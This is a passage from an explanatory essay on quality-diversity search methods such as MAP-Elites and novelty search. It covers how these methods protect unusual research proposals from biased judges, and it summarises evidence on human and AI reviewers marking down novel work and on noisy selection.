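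In this example E stays on the front with or without the penalty, but a small change to C's mark would make E's survival depend on it. If C's mark were 7.1 instead of 7.6, D would outscore one of its neighbours and have a local competition score of 1. The penalised E would also have a score of 1, and D would dominate it because D is more novel. Without the penalty, E would have a score of 2 and survive.

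A penalty can lower a member's local competition score by at most the number of its k neighbours that come from other niches. If a niche has m members, all closer to one another than to anything else, that number is k − (m − 1), or zero if m is greater than k. With the 15 neighbours that Lehman and Stanley used, a niche needs 16 members before its members' scores are fully protected. Mouret and Clune's objection that neighbours may be very different early in a search therefore matters in practice, since an unusual niche is also likely to be small at that stage.

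Dominated Novelty Search limits the penalty's effect in another way. Without the penalty, E's nearest higher-scoring proposals are C and B, at distances of 6.5 and 6.8, so its competition fitness is 6.65. The penalty adds D to the proposals that outscore E, which lowers E's competition fitness to 5.25. A larger penalty would not lower it further in this pool, because every proposal outside the niche already has a higher mark than E. E could still lose its place if enough other proposals had a competition fitness between 5.25 and 6.65.

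### When the penalty differs within a niche

The cancellation depends on E and F having the same penalty. A judge may penalize stranger proposals more. Suppose E has a true quality of 7.4 and a penalty of 2.0, while F, the more unusual one, has a true quality of 8.0 and a penalty of 3.1. Their marks are still 5.4 and 4.9, so MAP-Elites keeps E and discards F, even though F is the better proposal.

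Ignoring noise, the search picks the weaker of two proposals when the stronger one's penalty is larger by more than the difference in their quality. If the penalty rises with strangeness and the proposals in each niche are about equally good, each niche ends up with its most conventional proposal. The archive looks as varied as before because every niche still has a representative.

Smaller cells reduce the problem. If the penalty rises by at most v points per unit of distance, it can vary within one cell by at most v times the cell's width. With cells of width 0.25, E and F would no longer compete, so both would stay. But C would also get its own cell, and the search would have to divide its attempts at improvement among five elites instead of three.

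Smaller cells do not help if the judge penalises something the descriptor leaves out. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models both write and review papers. The model reviewers gave papers written by language models significantly higher marks than human papers on the same topic, a preference that human reviewers did not share. In an archive with one cell per topic, the human paper would tend to lose in every cell, however finely the user divided the topics. If the descriptor also included authorship, human papers would compete only with one another, and a constant penalty would not change which of them won. The user therefore needs some idea of what the judge is biased against to choose a descriptor that protects against it.

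### When the low mark is accurate

All these rules use only the marks, so if E is a mediocre proposal with a true quality of 5.4 and no penalty, the local rules keep it just as they would keep an undervalued one. With four places instead of three, Dominated Novelty Search would also keep F, marked 4.9, ahead of B, marked 8.0.

A user who wants the best proposal of every kind wants E even if its true quality is 5.4, but one who wants the highest total quality from a fixed number of places should protect E only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose there are four places and the user gives the last one to E instead of D. The total rises by 0.2 if E's true quality is 7.4 and falls by 1.8 if it is 5.4. The swap breaks even at a penalty of 1.8, so a user who thinks the penalty is either 2 or zero should make the swap only if at least 90% sure that the penalty is 2.

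Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse this trade-off for hiring. A committee chooses k finalists from two groups. Potential has the same distribution in both groups, and the chance that an applicant's potential is at least t is t^−(1+δ), so a few applicants are far better than the rest. The committee sees the true potential of the majority group but divides that of the other group by β. They study the Rooney Rule as a remedy, which reserves at least one finalist's place for the affected group. If all the finalists come from the majority, the best applicant from the other group replaces the lowest-ranked finalist.

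For two finalists and a large pool, Kleinberg and Raghavan give an exact condition for this to raise the expected total potential. Their formula, with δ = 1, gives these break-even points:

| Size of the affected group relative to the majority | Reserving a place raises total potential if |
|---|---|
| Equal | β is above about 1.85 |
| Half | β is above about 2.86 |
| A quarter | never |

When the groups are equal in size, reserving a place improves the expected result only if the committee sees less than about 54% of an applicant's true potential. When the affected group is small, its best member is often weaker than the finalist they replace, and below a certain size, reserving a place doesn't help on average, however strong the bias. If reserving a place helps with k finalists, it also helps with k + 1. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) reports that, with one affected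 group, the right number of reserved places brings the true quality of the selection close to the best possible, but the user has to know that number.

These results apply to unusual proposals only to the extent that they are as good, on average, as ordinary ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume equal distributions for both groups because they regard it as the basic case to understand. They note that the underlying differences between demographic groups often seem small compared with the effects of bias. The assumption is much less safe for kinds of research, because some methods may work better than others. If letters and diaries contain little usable information about floods, most proposals that rely on them will be weak, and a reserved place will usually go to a weak one.

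The same assumption limits attempts to use past decisions to measure the penalty. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate β from the number of offers that went to each group over several years. The estimate is 1, meaning no bias, when the affected group received as many offers as random selection would have given it. But a niche that wins less than its share may be facing a penalty or may contain weaker proposals, and the record of decisions looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge, such as the results of proposals that went ahead despite a low mark.

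### Where the global test sits

Local competition cannot protect a proposal that is rejected before it reaches the grid. If the search applies the minimum of 7 before anything enters the grid, A, B, C and D pass, the grid keeps A and D, and the cell for letters and diaries stays empty. If the minimum applies only after the search has finished, the user still receives just A and D from these six proposals, but E stays in the archive throughout the search and can become a parent. One of its offspring might land in a niche that the judge doesn't penalise, or might be good enough to pass despite the penalty.

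A user who knew the penalty could correct the early test by lowering that niche's minimum by the same amount. With a penalty of 2, the minimum would drop from 7 to 5. E would then pass and F would fail, as they would with no penalty and a minimum of 7.

The shared starting threshold in CMA-MAE, Fontaine and Nikolaidis's algorithm, is an early test of this kind. If the threshold is 7, E stays out of the archive. Its improvement of −1.6 also ranks it behind every candidate with a positive improvement, so the search tends to move away from that kind of proposal.

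If the starting threshold is low enough to let E in, the penalty gradually stops affecting where the search goes, because the cell's threshold moves towards penalised marks and so comes to include the penalty too. Once a cell has accepted n candidates, the penalty lowers the next one's improvement by:

p · (1 − a)^n

where a is the archive learning rate. (This assumes that the penalty hasn't changed which candidates got in.) With a = 0.5 and a penalty of 2, the loss is 2 points for the first candidate in a cell, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. With a = 0.01, the value that Fontaine and Nikolaidis use in their main experiments, it takes about 69 accepted candidates to halve the loss. At a = 0 the loss never shrinks, and at a = 1 it disappears once the cell has accepted a candidate.

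Global competition can also return when the search chooses parents. The MAP-Elites archive in the example holds A, D and E, and E's share of the attempts at improvement depends on the rule for choosing among them:

| How the search chooses a parent | E's share with the penalty | E's share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 33% | 33% |
| In proportion to the mark | 26% | 32% |
| Draw two at random, take the higher mark | 11% | 33% |
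| Always the highest mark | 0% | 0% |

(In the third row, the search may draw the same proposal twice.)

Cully and Demiris tested several of these choices on a robot-arm task like the one in the CMA-MAE experiments, running each version 20 times. When the search chose parents from the whole grid, favouring high scores made a negligible difference compared with choosing them uniformly. When it bred instead from a separate population of 200, selected by score, the collection covered the space poorly, even though the same grid stored the results. They think the population converged on high-scoring regions.

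Populations selected for novelty or curiosity also did badly, so small size was probably part of the problem. Still, an elite in the grid did little for its niche if the search rarely used it as a parent. The arm experiment had no biased judge. A large penalty from such a judge could do more harm when selection depends strongly on score than the mild preference for high scores did in that experiment.

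If the user makes the final selection by taking the two highest marks from the archive, they get A and D. If the penalty is 2, E is actually better than D, but the user still rejects it because of the penalty, even though it survived the whole search. A second assessment without the penalty, perhaps by a specialist in historical sources, would choose A and E.

Emelianov and colleagues also study two-stage selection, which they compare to a grant scheme that asks for a short abstract before the full proposal. Noisy but unbiased marks decide the shortlist, and the second stage reveals true quality. Shortlisting the same fraction of each group improves the final selection when the shortlist is either very long or only slightly longer than the number of places. For lengths in between, it can lower quality, but the loss is much smaller than the gains in the other cases. Equal shortlisting rates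 therefore help most clearly when the second stage can reject few candidates.

### Conditions for survival

The last column below shows the largest penalty E could receive and still survive in the example, assuming E's true quality is 7.4, F receives the same penalty, and the other marks don't change.

| Rule | An unusual proposal survives if | Largest penalty for E |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum T | Its true quality plus noise is at least T plus the penalty | 0.4 |
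| Top N marks | Fewer than N proposals of any kind have higher marks | just under 0.2 |
| Novelty and raw mark | Every proposal that is at least as novel has a lower mark | just under 0.2 |
| MAP-Elites | It has the highest mark in its own cell | no limit |
| Novelty search with local competition | Every proposal that is at least as novel outscores fewer of its own neighbours | no limit here, but just under 0.2 if C's mark is 7.1 |
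| Dominated Novelty Search, N places | Fewer than N proposals have a higher competition fitness | no limit here |
| Per-cell acceptance threshold | Its mark is above its cell's current threshold | just under 7.4 minus the starting threshold |

With a per-cell acceptance threshold, the condition only determines whether E enters the archive. If the learning rate is below 1, a worse proposal can later replace it. When a search combines several rules, the proposal has to satisfy each one in turn. For example, MAP-Elites alone sets no limit on the penalty E can have and still survive, but applying a minimum score of 7 before the grid limits that penalty to 0.4.

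## Do reviewers and AI judges mark unusual research down?

The flooding example assumed a judge who takes two points off every proposal based on letters and diaries. If real judges don't mark unusual research down, it needs less protection from them. There is plenty of evidence that reviewers are unreliable, but much of it is irrelevant here, because a judge can be wrong about a proposal for reasons unrelated to how unusual it is.

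### Noise, shared errors and penalties

Suppose several judges read a proposal that relies on old letters. If one gives it a 5 and another an 8, the marks are noisy, and averaging them helps. If the letters no longer exist and every judge overlooks this, they all overrate the proposal. Adding more judges of the same sort will not correct this shared error. A niche penalty is a shared error that lowers the marks of a whole kind of proposal, for example because judges generally distrust letters as a source.

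How much averaging helps depends on how alike the judges' errors are. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of n marks has an error with this standard deviation:

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ = 1, averaging the scores of four judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.5. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, averaging four scores reduces it only to 0.79, and adding more judges can't reduce it below about 0.71.

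| Problem | Average more judges of the same sort | Compare only within a niche |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shrinks | Remains |
| Shared error about one proposal | Remains | Remains |
| Penalty on a whole niche | Remains | Cancels |

Local competition corrects only the penalty on unusual research. A study showing that reviewers disagree, or that they all missed the same flaw, therefore doesn't support using it.

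### An experiment in grant review

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a real grant competition at a US medical school into an experiment. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators scored the likely impact of each proposal from 1 to 10, without knowing who wrote it or what anyone else thought of it.

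The scores were noisy. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation, and differences in how strict the evaluators were explained another 19%.

To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so six new pairs would give it a share of 9%. The researchers ranked the proposals by this share and compared the ranking with the scores.

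The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, so evaluators seem to have preferred moderate originality. A penalty on high novelty would be a problem for MAP-Elites because it could favour the more conventional of two proposals in the same cell.

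The estimated drop in scores for novel proposals depends heavily on holding other things equal. Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random but couldn't do the same with novelty, so they adjusted for topic, presentation and the author's publication record. They could do this for only 689 of the scores, which cover about 50 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. Without any adjustment, the estimated drop was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

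The unadjusted figure is the relevant one for a search that applies a minimum mark, because the search uses the marks as they are. It suggests that novel proposals would be at little disadvantage on average. The adjusted figure suggests that they scored well below ordinary proposals with similar topics, authors and presentation. Boudreau and colleagues argue that factors they did not control for are unlikely to explain this gap, since adding more controls generally widened it. They think evaluators misread ideas from outside the framework they know, but they cannot rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

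They found no sign that evaluators disagreed more about novel proposals than about others. Novel proposals therefore apparently lacked the advantage that noisier marks give in Emelianov and colleagues' model.

The random assignment supports a firmer conclusion about expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that this is because experts notice more flaws. Ranking proposals by their closest experts' scores alone would have moved each one by an average of about 32 places out of 150. A specialist in historical sources might therefore judge a proposal based on letters more harshly than a hydrologist would, even if the specialist is better at telling good proposals from bad.

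### How novel papers fare after publication

If evaluators undervalue novel work, that work should do better later than its early marks suggest. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked citations to 661,643 research articles from 2001 over 15 years. To measure novelty, they counted the pairs of journals in each article's reference list that no article since 1980 had cited together. They gave a new pair more weight if other articles rarely cited the two journals alongside the same third journals.

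One of their examples is a paper showing that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme involved in controlling genes, which suggested a new use against cancer. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine pairs were new, enough to put the paper among the most novel 1% in its field. Some 89% of all the papers had no new pairs.

Wang and colleagues compared the most novel 1% in each field with papers that had no new pairs, after adjusting for field, number of references and team size:

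| Outcome over 15 years | Highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Odds of being in the most cited 1% | 57% higher |
| Odds of being in the most cited 10% rather than the middle 80% | 18% higher |
| Odds of being in the least cited 10% rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Odds of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields | 95% higher |
| Odds of being in the top 1% for citations from their own field | No significant difference |

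When citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited 1%. They had a significant advantage only from the fourth year, and within their own field they were at a disadvantage for the first seven years. A funder who judged papers by two years of citations would therefore underrate novel work relative to its eventual influence. This is good evidence of a penalty in early citation counts, but it doesn't measure how reviewers judge novel work.

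The evidence about reviewers is less direct. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) about 17% lower than for comparable papers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that novel papers have more trouble getting into leading journals. But the data cover only published papers, so they don't show how many novel papers those journals rejected or how many were never submitted to them.

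The long-run success of novel papers also doesn't prove that they were better on average when reviewers first saw them. Their citations varied more, which produces more hits and more failures. If journals did demand more of novel work, the weakest of it would have gone unpublished, and the papers counted would be a stronger group than the ones reviewers saw. The novelty measure also partly selects for success, because a new pair counted only if later papers used it again within three years. Wang and colleagues checked whether their main results depended on choices like this one.

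Earlier studies disagree about whether unusual research receives more or fewer citations. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which papers with unusual keyword combinations received fewer, and another in which innovative biochemistry research received more.

### When reviewers prefer what looks novel

Reviewers can also err in favour of ideas that seem original. In a study of language technology research, experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than those of human experts, and gave them higher average marks for excitement and expected effectiveness. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested how such ideas fared when people carried them out.

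They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea, without revealing where it came from. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. A group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas. The table compares these scores with the ones the ideas had received beforehand, all out of ten:

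| | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the human ideas, on every measure. The AI ideas also ended up with lower average scores, but with only 43 projects that difference was not significant. Scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, and AI ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A strict minimum initial score would therefore have been a poor way to choose which ideas to carry out.

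Part of the reason is that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work. Once there were results, reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on simpler ones, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. The first reviewers seem to have shared this error, so asking more people to read the same untested proposals would probably not have removed it. In six AI projects, the researchers also used an automatic evaluation instead of a planned study with human participants, but excluding these projects did not change the conclusions.

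If AI-written ideas count as a niche, the first reviewers overrated that niche by about 1.35 points relative to human ideas, since its overall score later fell by that much more. This is weak evidence about how reviewers treat methods as unfamiliar as letters and diaries are to a flood modeller, because all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. The two groups differed more in who wrote them than in the kind of research they proposed.

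### AI judges

Search systems such as SciDER use a language model to rank ideas, so the model's errors affect which ideas survive. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites three 2026 studies of AI judges. In one, the judges disagreed with experts about how novel ideas were. In another, they were worse than experts at comparing ideas, and in the third they rated unsound ideas as sound. These findings are reasons to distrust the judges' scores, but none of them implies that AI judges mark unusual ideas down more than ordinary ones. A judge that passes unsound ideas might even overrate an unusual proposal that doesn't work.

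Another finding is closer to a penalty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which paper reviews written by language models focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. If a human panel adds a point to a flooding proposal for originality and an AI judge does not, the proposal scores a point lower with the AI judge, even though that judge took nothing off for the use of letters and diaries. Whether this counts as a penalty depends on whether the human panel was right to add the point.

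The preference for model-written papers in *LLM-REVal* penalizes human-written papers, so it would put unusual research at a disadvantage only if humans were more likely to have written it.

Using several models as judges may not help much. Zhong and colleagues cite studies that found language models generate very similar ideas, both within one model and across different models. If their judgments are also similar, their errors will be correlated, and a panel of models will behave like a smaller panel of independent judges. However, those studies looked at what models write, and their judgments may be less similar.

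### IdeaTaste and proposals that no human paper shares

Zhong and colleagues asked whether AI systems choose the same research as human scientists. They collected the literature up to 2025 in four areas of computer science and had agents based on six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from it. They compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas released in the first eight months of 2026.

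A language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed under each heading. Agreement counted for more under headings where human papers rarely agree. In machine learning systems, for example, 28% of human papers shared a problem with another human paper retrieved in the comparison, but only 4% shared an approach. Each heading's weight was −log₂ of this proportion, so a shared approach counted about two and a half times as much as a shared problem.

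On average, the AI proposals matched human ideas only 18% as well as human papers matched one another. The figure for the literature they cited was 26%. The agents found the same problems and motivations far more often than the same approaches. Larger groups of agents and more information about the field did little to close the gap.

A proposal that no human paper shares could be a neglected opportunity or a bad idea. To find out, Zhong and colleagues gave 192 documents to 11 experienced reviewers, who did not know which were AI proposals and which were human papers. The scores run from 0 to 100, and each row covers 48 documents:

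| | Expected success | Feasibility | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with an AI counterpart | 69.0 | 74.5 | 50.0 |
| Human papers without one | 72.4 | 76.3 | 49.0 |
| AI proposals with a human counterpart | 54.2 | 66.2 | 39.2 |
| AI proposals without one | 46.6 | 61.5 | 37.9 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched AI proposals were the least likely to succeed, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these are weaker directions rather than overlooked ones. They may well be right, but nobody carried out the proposals, so the low scores in the table could also come from reviewers marking down good approaches because they were unfamiliar.

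Prejudice against AI writing probably doesn't explain the gap between the last two rows, because reviewers guessed that about 86% of both the matched and the unmatched AI proposals came from an AI. But such prejudice could have lowered the scores in both rows compared with the human papers.

Some evidence also points against a general preference for the familiar. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating of the six models, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's matched far fewer and received the highest, 46.9. AI proposals with no human counterpart scored almost eight points lower on expected success, but only about one point lower on overall rating. A search with a minimum on expected success would therefore penalize these proposals more than one with a minimum on overall rating.

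### How to measure a niche penalty

To measure a penalty, someone has to compare marks with results, and do it separately for each niche. Si and colleagues' study is a useful model, with kinds of research in place of human and AI authorship:

1. Define the niches before looking at any marks.
2. Have the judge mark every proposal.
3. Pick proposals at random from each niche, including ones with low marks, and carry them out.
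4. Have people who don't know the marks assess the results.
5. Compare the average result with the average mark in each niche.

If both use the same scale, the penalty on niche k relative to a reference niche is:

penalty = (average result − average mark in niche k) − (average result − average mark in the reference niche)

Suppose proposals based on letters get an average mark of 5.2 and their results later average 6.9, while proposals based on simulations get 7.5 and their results average 7.2. The penalty on letters is then 1.7 − (−0.3), or 2 points. Subtracting the gap for simulations, the reference niche, removes any general tendency for results to be better or worse than expected. The same formula gives Si and colleagues' AI ideas a penalty of −1.35, the bonus described above.

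A simpler test, taking a proposal with the same mark from each niche and seeing which does better, is misleading because marks are noisy. Suppose that true quality averages 7 for simulations and 5 for letters, and that quality within each niche and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. Because marks are partly luck, the best guess at the true quality of a simulation marked 6 is halfway between its mark and the niche average, or 6.5. If the judge takes two points off letters, a letters proposal marked 6 would have got 8 without the penalty. The best guess for it is halfway between 8 and 5, which is also 6.5. The two would do equally well on average, so the comparison would not reveal the penalty.

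Step 3 is the hardest to arrange, because funders normally fund only the proposals they like. A funder could instead reserve some money for a lottery among all applicants, but would then support some projects that look weak. The step also takes many hours of work. If the difference between result and mark has a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 32 projects in each of two niches, the estimated penalty would have a standard error of 0.5. That is enough to detect a penalty of 2 points, but a penalty of 1 would be borderline. At about 100 hours per project, as in Si and colleagues' study, the 64 projects would take about 6,400 hours.

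The measure of results also has to be free of the penalty on unusual work. Si and colleagues used a second set of reviewers, who had evidence that the first set lacked but may have shared some of their preferences. Because of the problem that Wang and colleagues found, the same novel work could look overrated when judged by citations after two years and underrated after 15. Where an objective test exists, such as whether a flood forecast was right, it avoids both problems.

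### Percentile ranks in grant panels

A funder can correct for some penalties without measuring them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, sends applications to panels that each cover a group of topics. Panel members score an application from 1, the best, to 9, and the average is multiplied by ten. For many grants, the NIH then converts this score into a percentile by ranking the application among those that the same panel has reviewed in its current round and the two before it:

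percentile = 100 · (k − 0.5)/N

where k is the application's rank and N is the number of applications. Suppose an application scores 30 in a strict panel and ranks 10th out of 100. Its percentile is 9.5. In a lenient panel the same score might rank 30th out of 100, for a percentile of 29.5. If a funder supported everything up to the 15th percentile, only the application in the strict panel would succeed.

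This is a form of local competition in which each panel is a niche. It removes the effect of any strictness that a panel applies equally to everything it reads. Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, because a panel of close specialists would probably give lower scores than a panel of outsiders.

Percentiles don't correct for a penalty on unusual proposals when those proposals share a panel with conventional ones. If a panel on flood modelling receives 95 simulations and five proposals based on letters, and takes two points off each of the five, they are ranked against the simulations with the full penalty. This will often happen to proposals that are unusual for their field, because there are too few of them to have their own panel. A separate panel would cancel a constant penalty, but a percentile calculated from five applications would be very coarse, and the best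 of the five would get a percentile of 10 however weak it was.

Percentiles also hide differences in quality between panels. If one panel's applications are much better than another's, a single cutoff still treats the 10th percentile in each as equal. A funder who wants the best research overall would then reject good applications in one field to support weaker ones in another.

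## What can go wrong when quality is compared only within a niche?

A search with local competition uses the descriptor to decide which niche each candidate competes in, much as a funder with a separate review panel for each field has to decide which panel reads each application. If the descriptor puts a candidate in the wrong niche, local competition no longer protects it.

### Descriptors decide who gets protection

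Suppose a new proposal, G, arrives in the flooding search, where the judge takes two points off anything based on letters and diaries. G reconstructs past floods from letters, then uses a small simulation to turn the reported water levels into flow rates. Its true quality is 8, so the judge gives it a 6. If the search files G under letters, it replaces E, which has a mark of 5.4. If the search files G under simulations, it loses to A, which has a mark of 8.5, and it would lose even without the penalty.

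Proposal H is an ordinary simulation that mentions an old diary in its introduction, and its mark is 7.2. If the search files it under letters, H replaces E, and the archive loses its only real letters proposal. Coverage doesn't reveal the loss, because the cell is still full. *Extract-QD Framework* gives a similar example from robotics, in which a faulty sensor shows a robot walking on three legs when it uses all four. No true three-legged gait can match the speed of this four-legged one, so *Extract-QD Framework* concludes that the true ones would disappear from the archive.

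Descriptors can also protect differences that nobody cares about. Suppose one dimension is the number of rivers a proposal covers. A search could copy one simulation ten times, change only the number of rivers, and fill ten empty cells. If each copy scores 8, the QD-score rises by 80, although the user has gained almost nothing. This can happen easily because MAP-Elites accepts any candidate that lands in an empty cell.

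### When one model assigns both niche and mark

A robot's descriptor usually comes from a sensor or a simulator. A sensor can't classify a research proposal, so a designer may use a language model instead, often the same one that rates the proposal's quality.

Using the same model to classify and score entries has an advantage if the model takes two points off anything it classifies as relying on letters. When it misfiles H under letters, it also lowers H's score from 7.2 to 5.2, and H loses to E. If one model misfiles H under letters but a separate scoring model correctly identifies it as a simulation, H keeps its 7.2 and wins the cell.

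Problems arise when the model doesn't recognise a proposal as a different kind. It may mistake G for a simulation with strange data, and that one error would both put G in the simulation niche and get it scored as a weak example. Using a separate model to assign niches would help if it made different mistakes, but language models may share many of their mistakes.

A user can check for this by giving specialists a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones, and asking them to assign each one to a cell without seeing the model's answers. Checking only the archive would miss proposals like G, which the search has already discarded.

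Learned descriptors are a partial solution. A program finds a few numbers that capture the main differences among the candidates, so the user doesn't have to choose the dimensions or list every kind of proposal in advance. Dominated Novelty Search has done well with descriptors learned during the search. But because these descriptors capture only the main differences, they can leave out a rare one.

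Suppose 98 of 100 proposals are simulations and two rely on letters. The letters proposals lie 8 units from the simulations along one dimension, while writing style varies along another with a standard deviation of 1.5 units. The variances are:

method: 0.02 × 0.98 × 8² ≈ 1.25

style: 1.5² = 2.25

If the program keeps only the dimension with the larger variance, it keeps writing style, and the letters proposals are scattered among the simulations. If ten of the hundred proposals were letters proposals, the variance for method would be 5.76 and the program would keep method instead. A descriptor learned this way may therefore distinguish an unusual kind only once it has become fairly common. Adding a hand-chosen dimension for method would avoid this, but the user would have to know that method matters.

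### Local contests can be deceptive

Even when every candidate is in the right cell, competition within cells can mislead the search. Pugh, Soros and Stanley tested this in *Quality Diversity* with simulated robots that had to drive through mazes. As in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, the score rewarded finishing close to the goal, and dead ends could trap the search.

They used two descriptors. One was the robot's final position. The other recorded which of four compass directions the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. Final position, which Lehman and Stanley had also used, is closely related to quality, but direction is largely unrelated to it because a robot can face every combination of directions without leaving a dead end.

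The experiment compared 15 methods: selection by score alone, five algorithms with each of two descriptors, and four algorithms that used both descriptors at once. Each method had 20 runs on each of three mazes. Runs were limited to 250,000 evaluations on the small maze and one million on the two harder ones.

In both harder mazes, every method that used only the direction descriptor made significantly less progress towards the goal than selection by score alone. This included MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition. In the hardest maze, only one direction-based method reached the goal at all, with two solutions in its 20 runs. All the methods that used final position, alone or with direction, made significantly more progress than selection by score. (Pugh and colleagues did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact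 ranking of methods.)

In the hardest maze, direction-based methods made less progress and also had lower QD-scores for direction, the kind of variety they were searching for. Methods guided by final position found better robots for the direction cells, even though they ignored direction during the search. So even a user who might accept less progress in exchange for variety in direction would have done better there with the position-guided methods.

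In the small maze, a search could fill every cell of the grid and still fail. With the direction descriptor, most MAP-Elites runs had QD-scores between 950,000 and 1,000,000, out of a possible 1,024,000, but three runs reached only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. All three had full grids, but many of their robots only drove around inside the main trap. In the worst run, the average cell scored about 411 out of 1,000.

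Strict elitism can discard the more promising of two solutions in the same niche. Suppose two robots have faced the same directions, so they share a cell. One is stuck against the wall nearest the goal, and the other has turned back and is about to leave the trap. Even though the robots compete only within their cell, MAP-Elites keeps the stuck one because it is closer to the goal in a straight line, and discards the other.

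### Two descriptors, or a second place in each cell

One remedy is to search with two descriptors at once, one for the variety the user wants and one related to quality. The simplest version keeps two MAP-Elites grids, takes equal numbers of parents from each, and offers every child to both. A robot that loses the competition for its cell in the direction grid can then survive in the other grid because it finished somewhere new.

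The most consistent version was based on novelty search and ranked robots on three objectives: novelty of final position, novelty of direction, and the share of neighbours with similar directions that a robot outscored. It was among the best on QD-score in all three mazes. In the hardest maze, novelty search with local competition guided by final position alone reached a similar QD-score, but more slowly.

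Pugh and colleagues kept the two descriptors separate because merging them into one grid would multiply the number of cells. To check whether the extra descriptor is suitable, they suggest running plain novelty search with it. If that search does no better than selection by score, the descriptor probably won't help the main search escape dead ends.

This remedy is harder to apply to research proposals than to mazes, where final position is an obvious feature to choose. For flood research, the user would need a feature where exploring new values tends to lead to better proposals. The range of past floods that a method can explain might work, but someone would have to test it.

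The other remedy adds a second slot to each cell. The elite keeps the first slot as usual, and any candidate that loses to it has a 30% chance of taking the second, whatever its score. The occupants of both slots can become parents, so a robot that has just left the trap might survive long enough to have useful offspring.

When the descriptor was final position, this change significantly improved progress in both harder mazes. The two solutions in the hardest maze came from the direction-based method. The change therefore helped, but it did little to make up for an unsuitable descriptor.

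A second place could also help a good proposal that loses its cell because the judge penalises it more than its neighbour, but probably not for long. Each later loser has a 30% chance of replacing whichever proposal holds the second place, so the good proposal would have only about a 3% chance of still being there after ten more losers.

### Lucky elites

Noise is another problem, because each elite is the highest scorer among many candidates. Suppose a cell receives 100 equally good proposals and the judge's marks vary randomly. MAP-Elites keeps the proposal with the highest mark, which it got by luck.

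Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of this effect when true quality and noise both follow bell curves. Leaving out any error that all the candidates share, the winner's score is too high on average by:

κₙ · e²/√(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of true quality, and κₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. The table gives the inflation in units of e:

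| Candidates compared | All equally good (s = 0) | Quality varies as much as noise (s = e) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |

If the noise has a standard deviation of half a point and all the proposals are equally good, the elite's mark is about 0.8 points too high after ten proposals and 1.25 points too high after 100. This matters when a user compares elites from different cells at the end. If every proposal has a true quality of 7, but the search has tried 100 simulation proposals and only ten letters proposals, the best simulation proposal will appear about half a point better than the best letters proposal.

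Lucky elites also block better candidates. If an elite's score is 2.5 standard deviations too high, a newcomer that is truly better by one standard deviation beats it only about 7% of the time. MAP-Elites never re-evaluates the elite, so the inflated score stays until a newcomer scores higher.

Global selection has the same weakness. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over groups of small language models that write code. Scores fell by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of relying on one.

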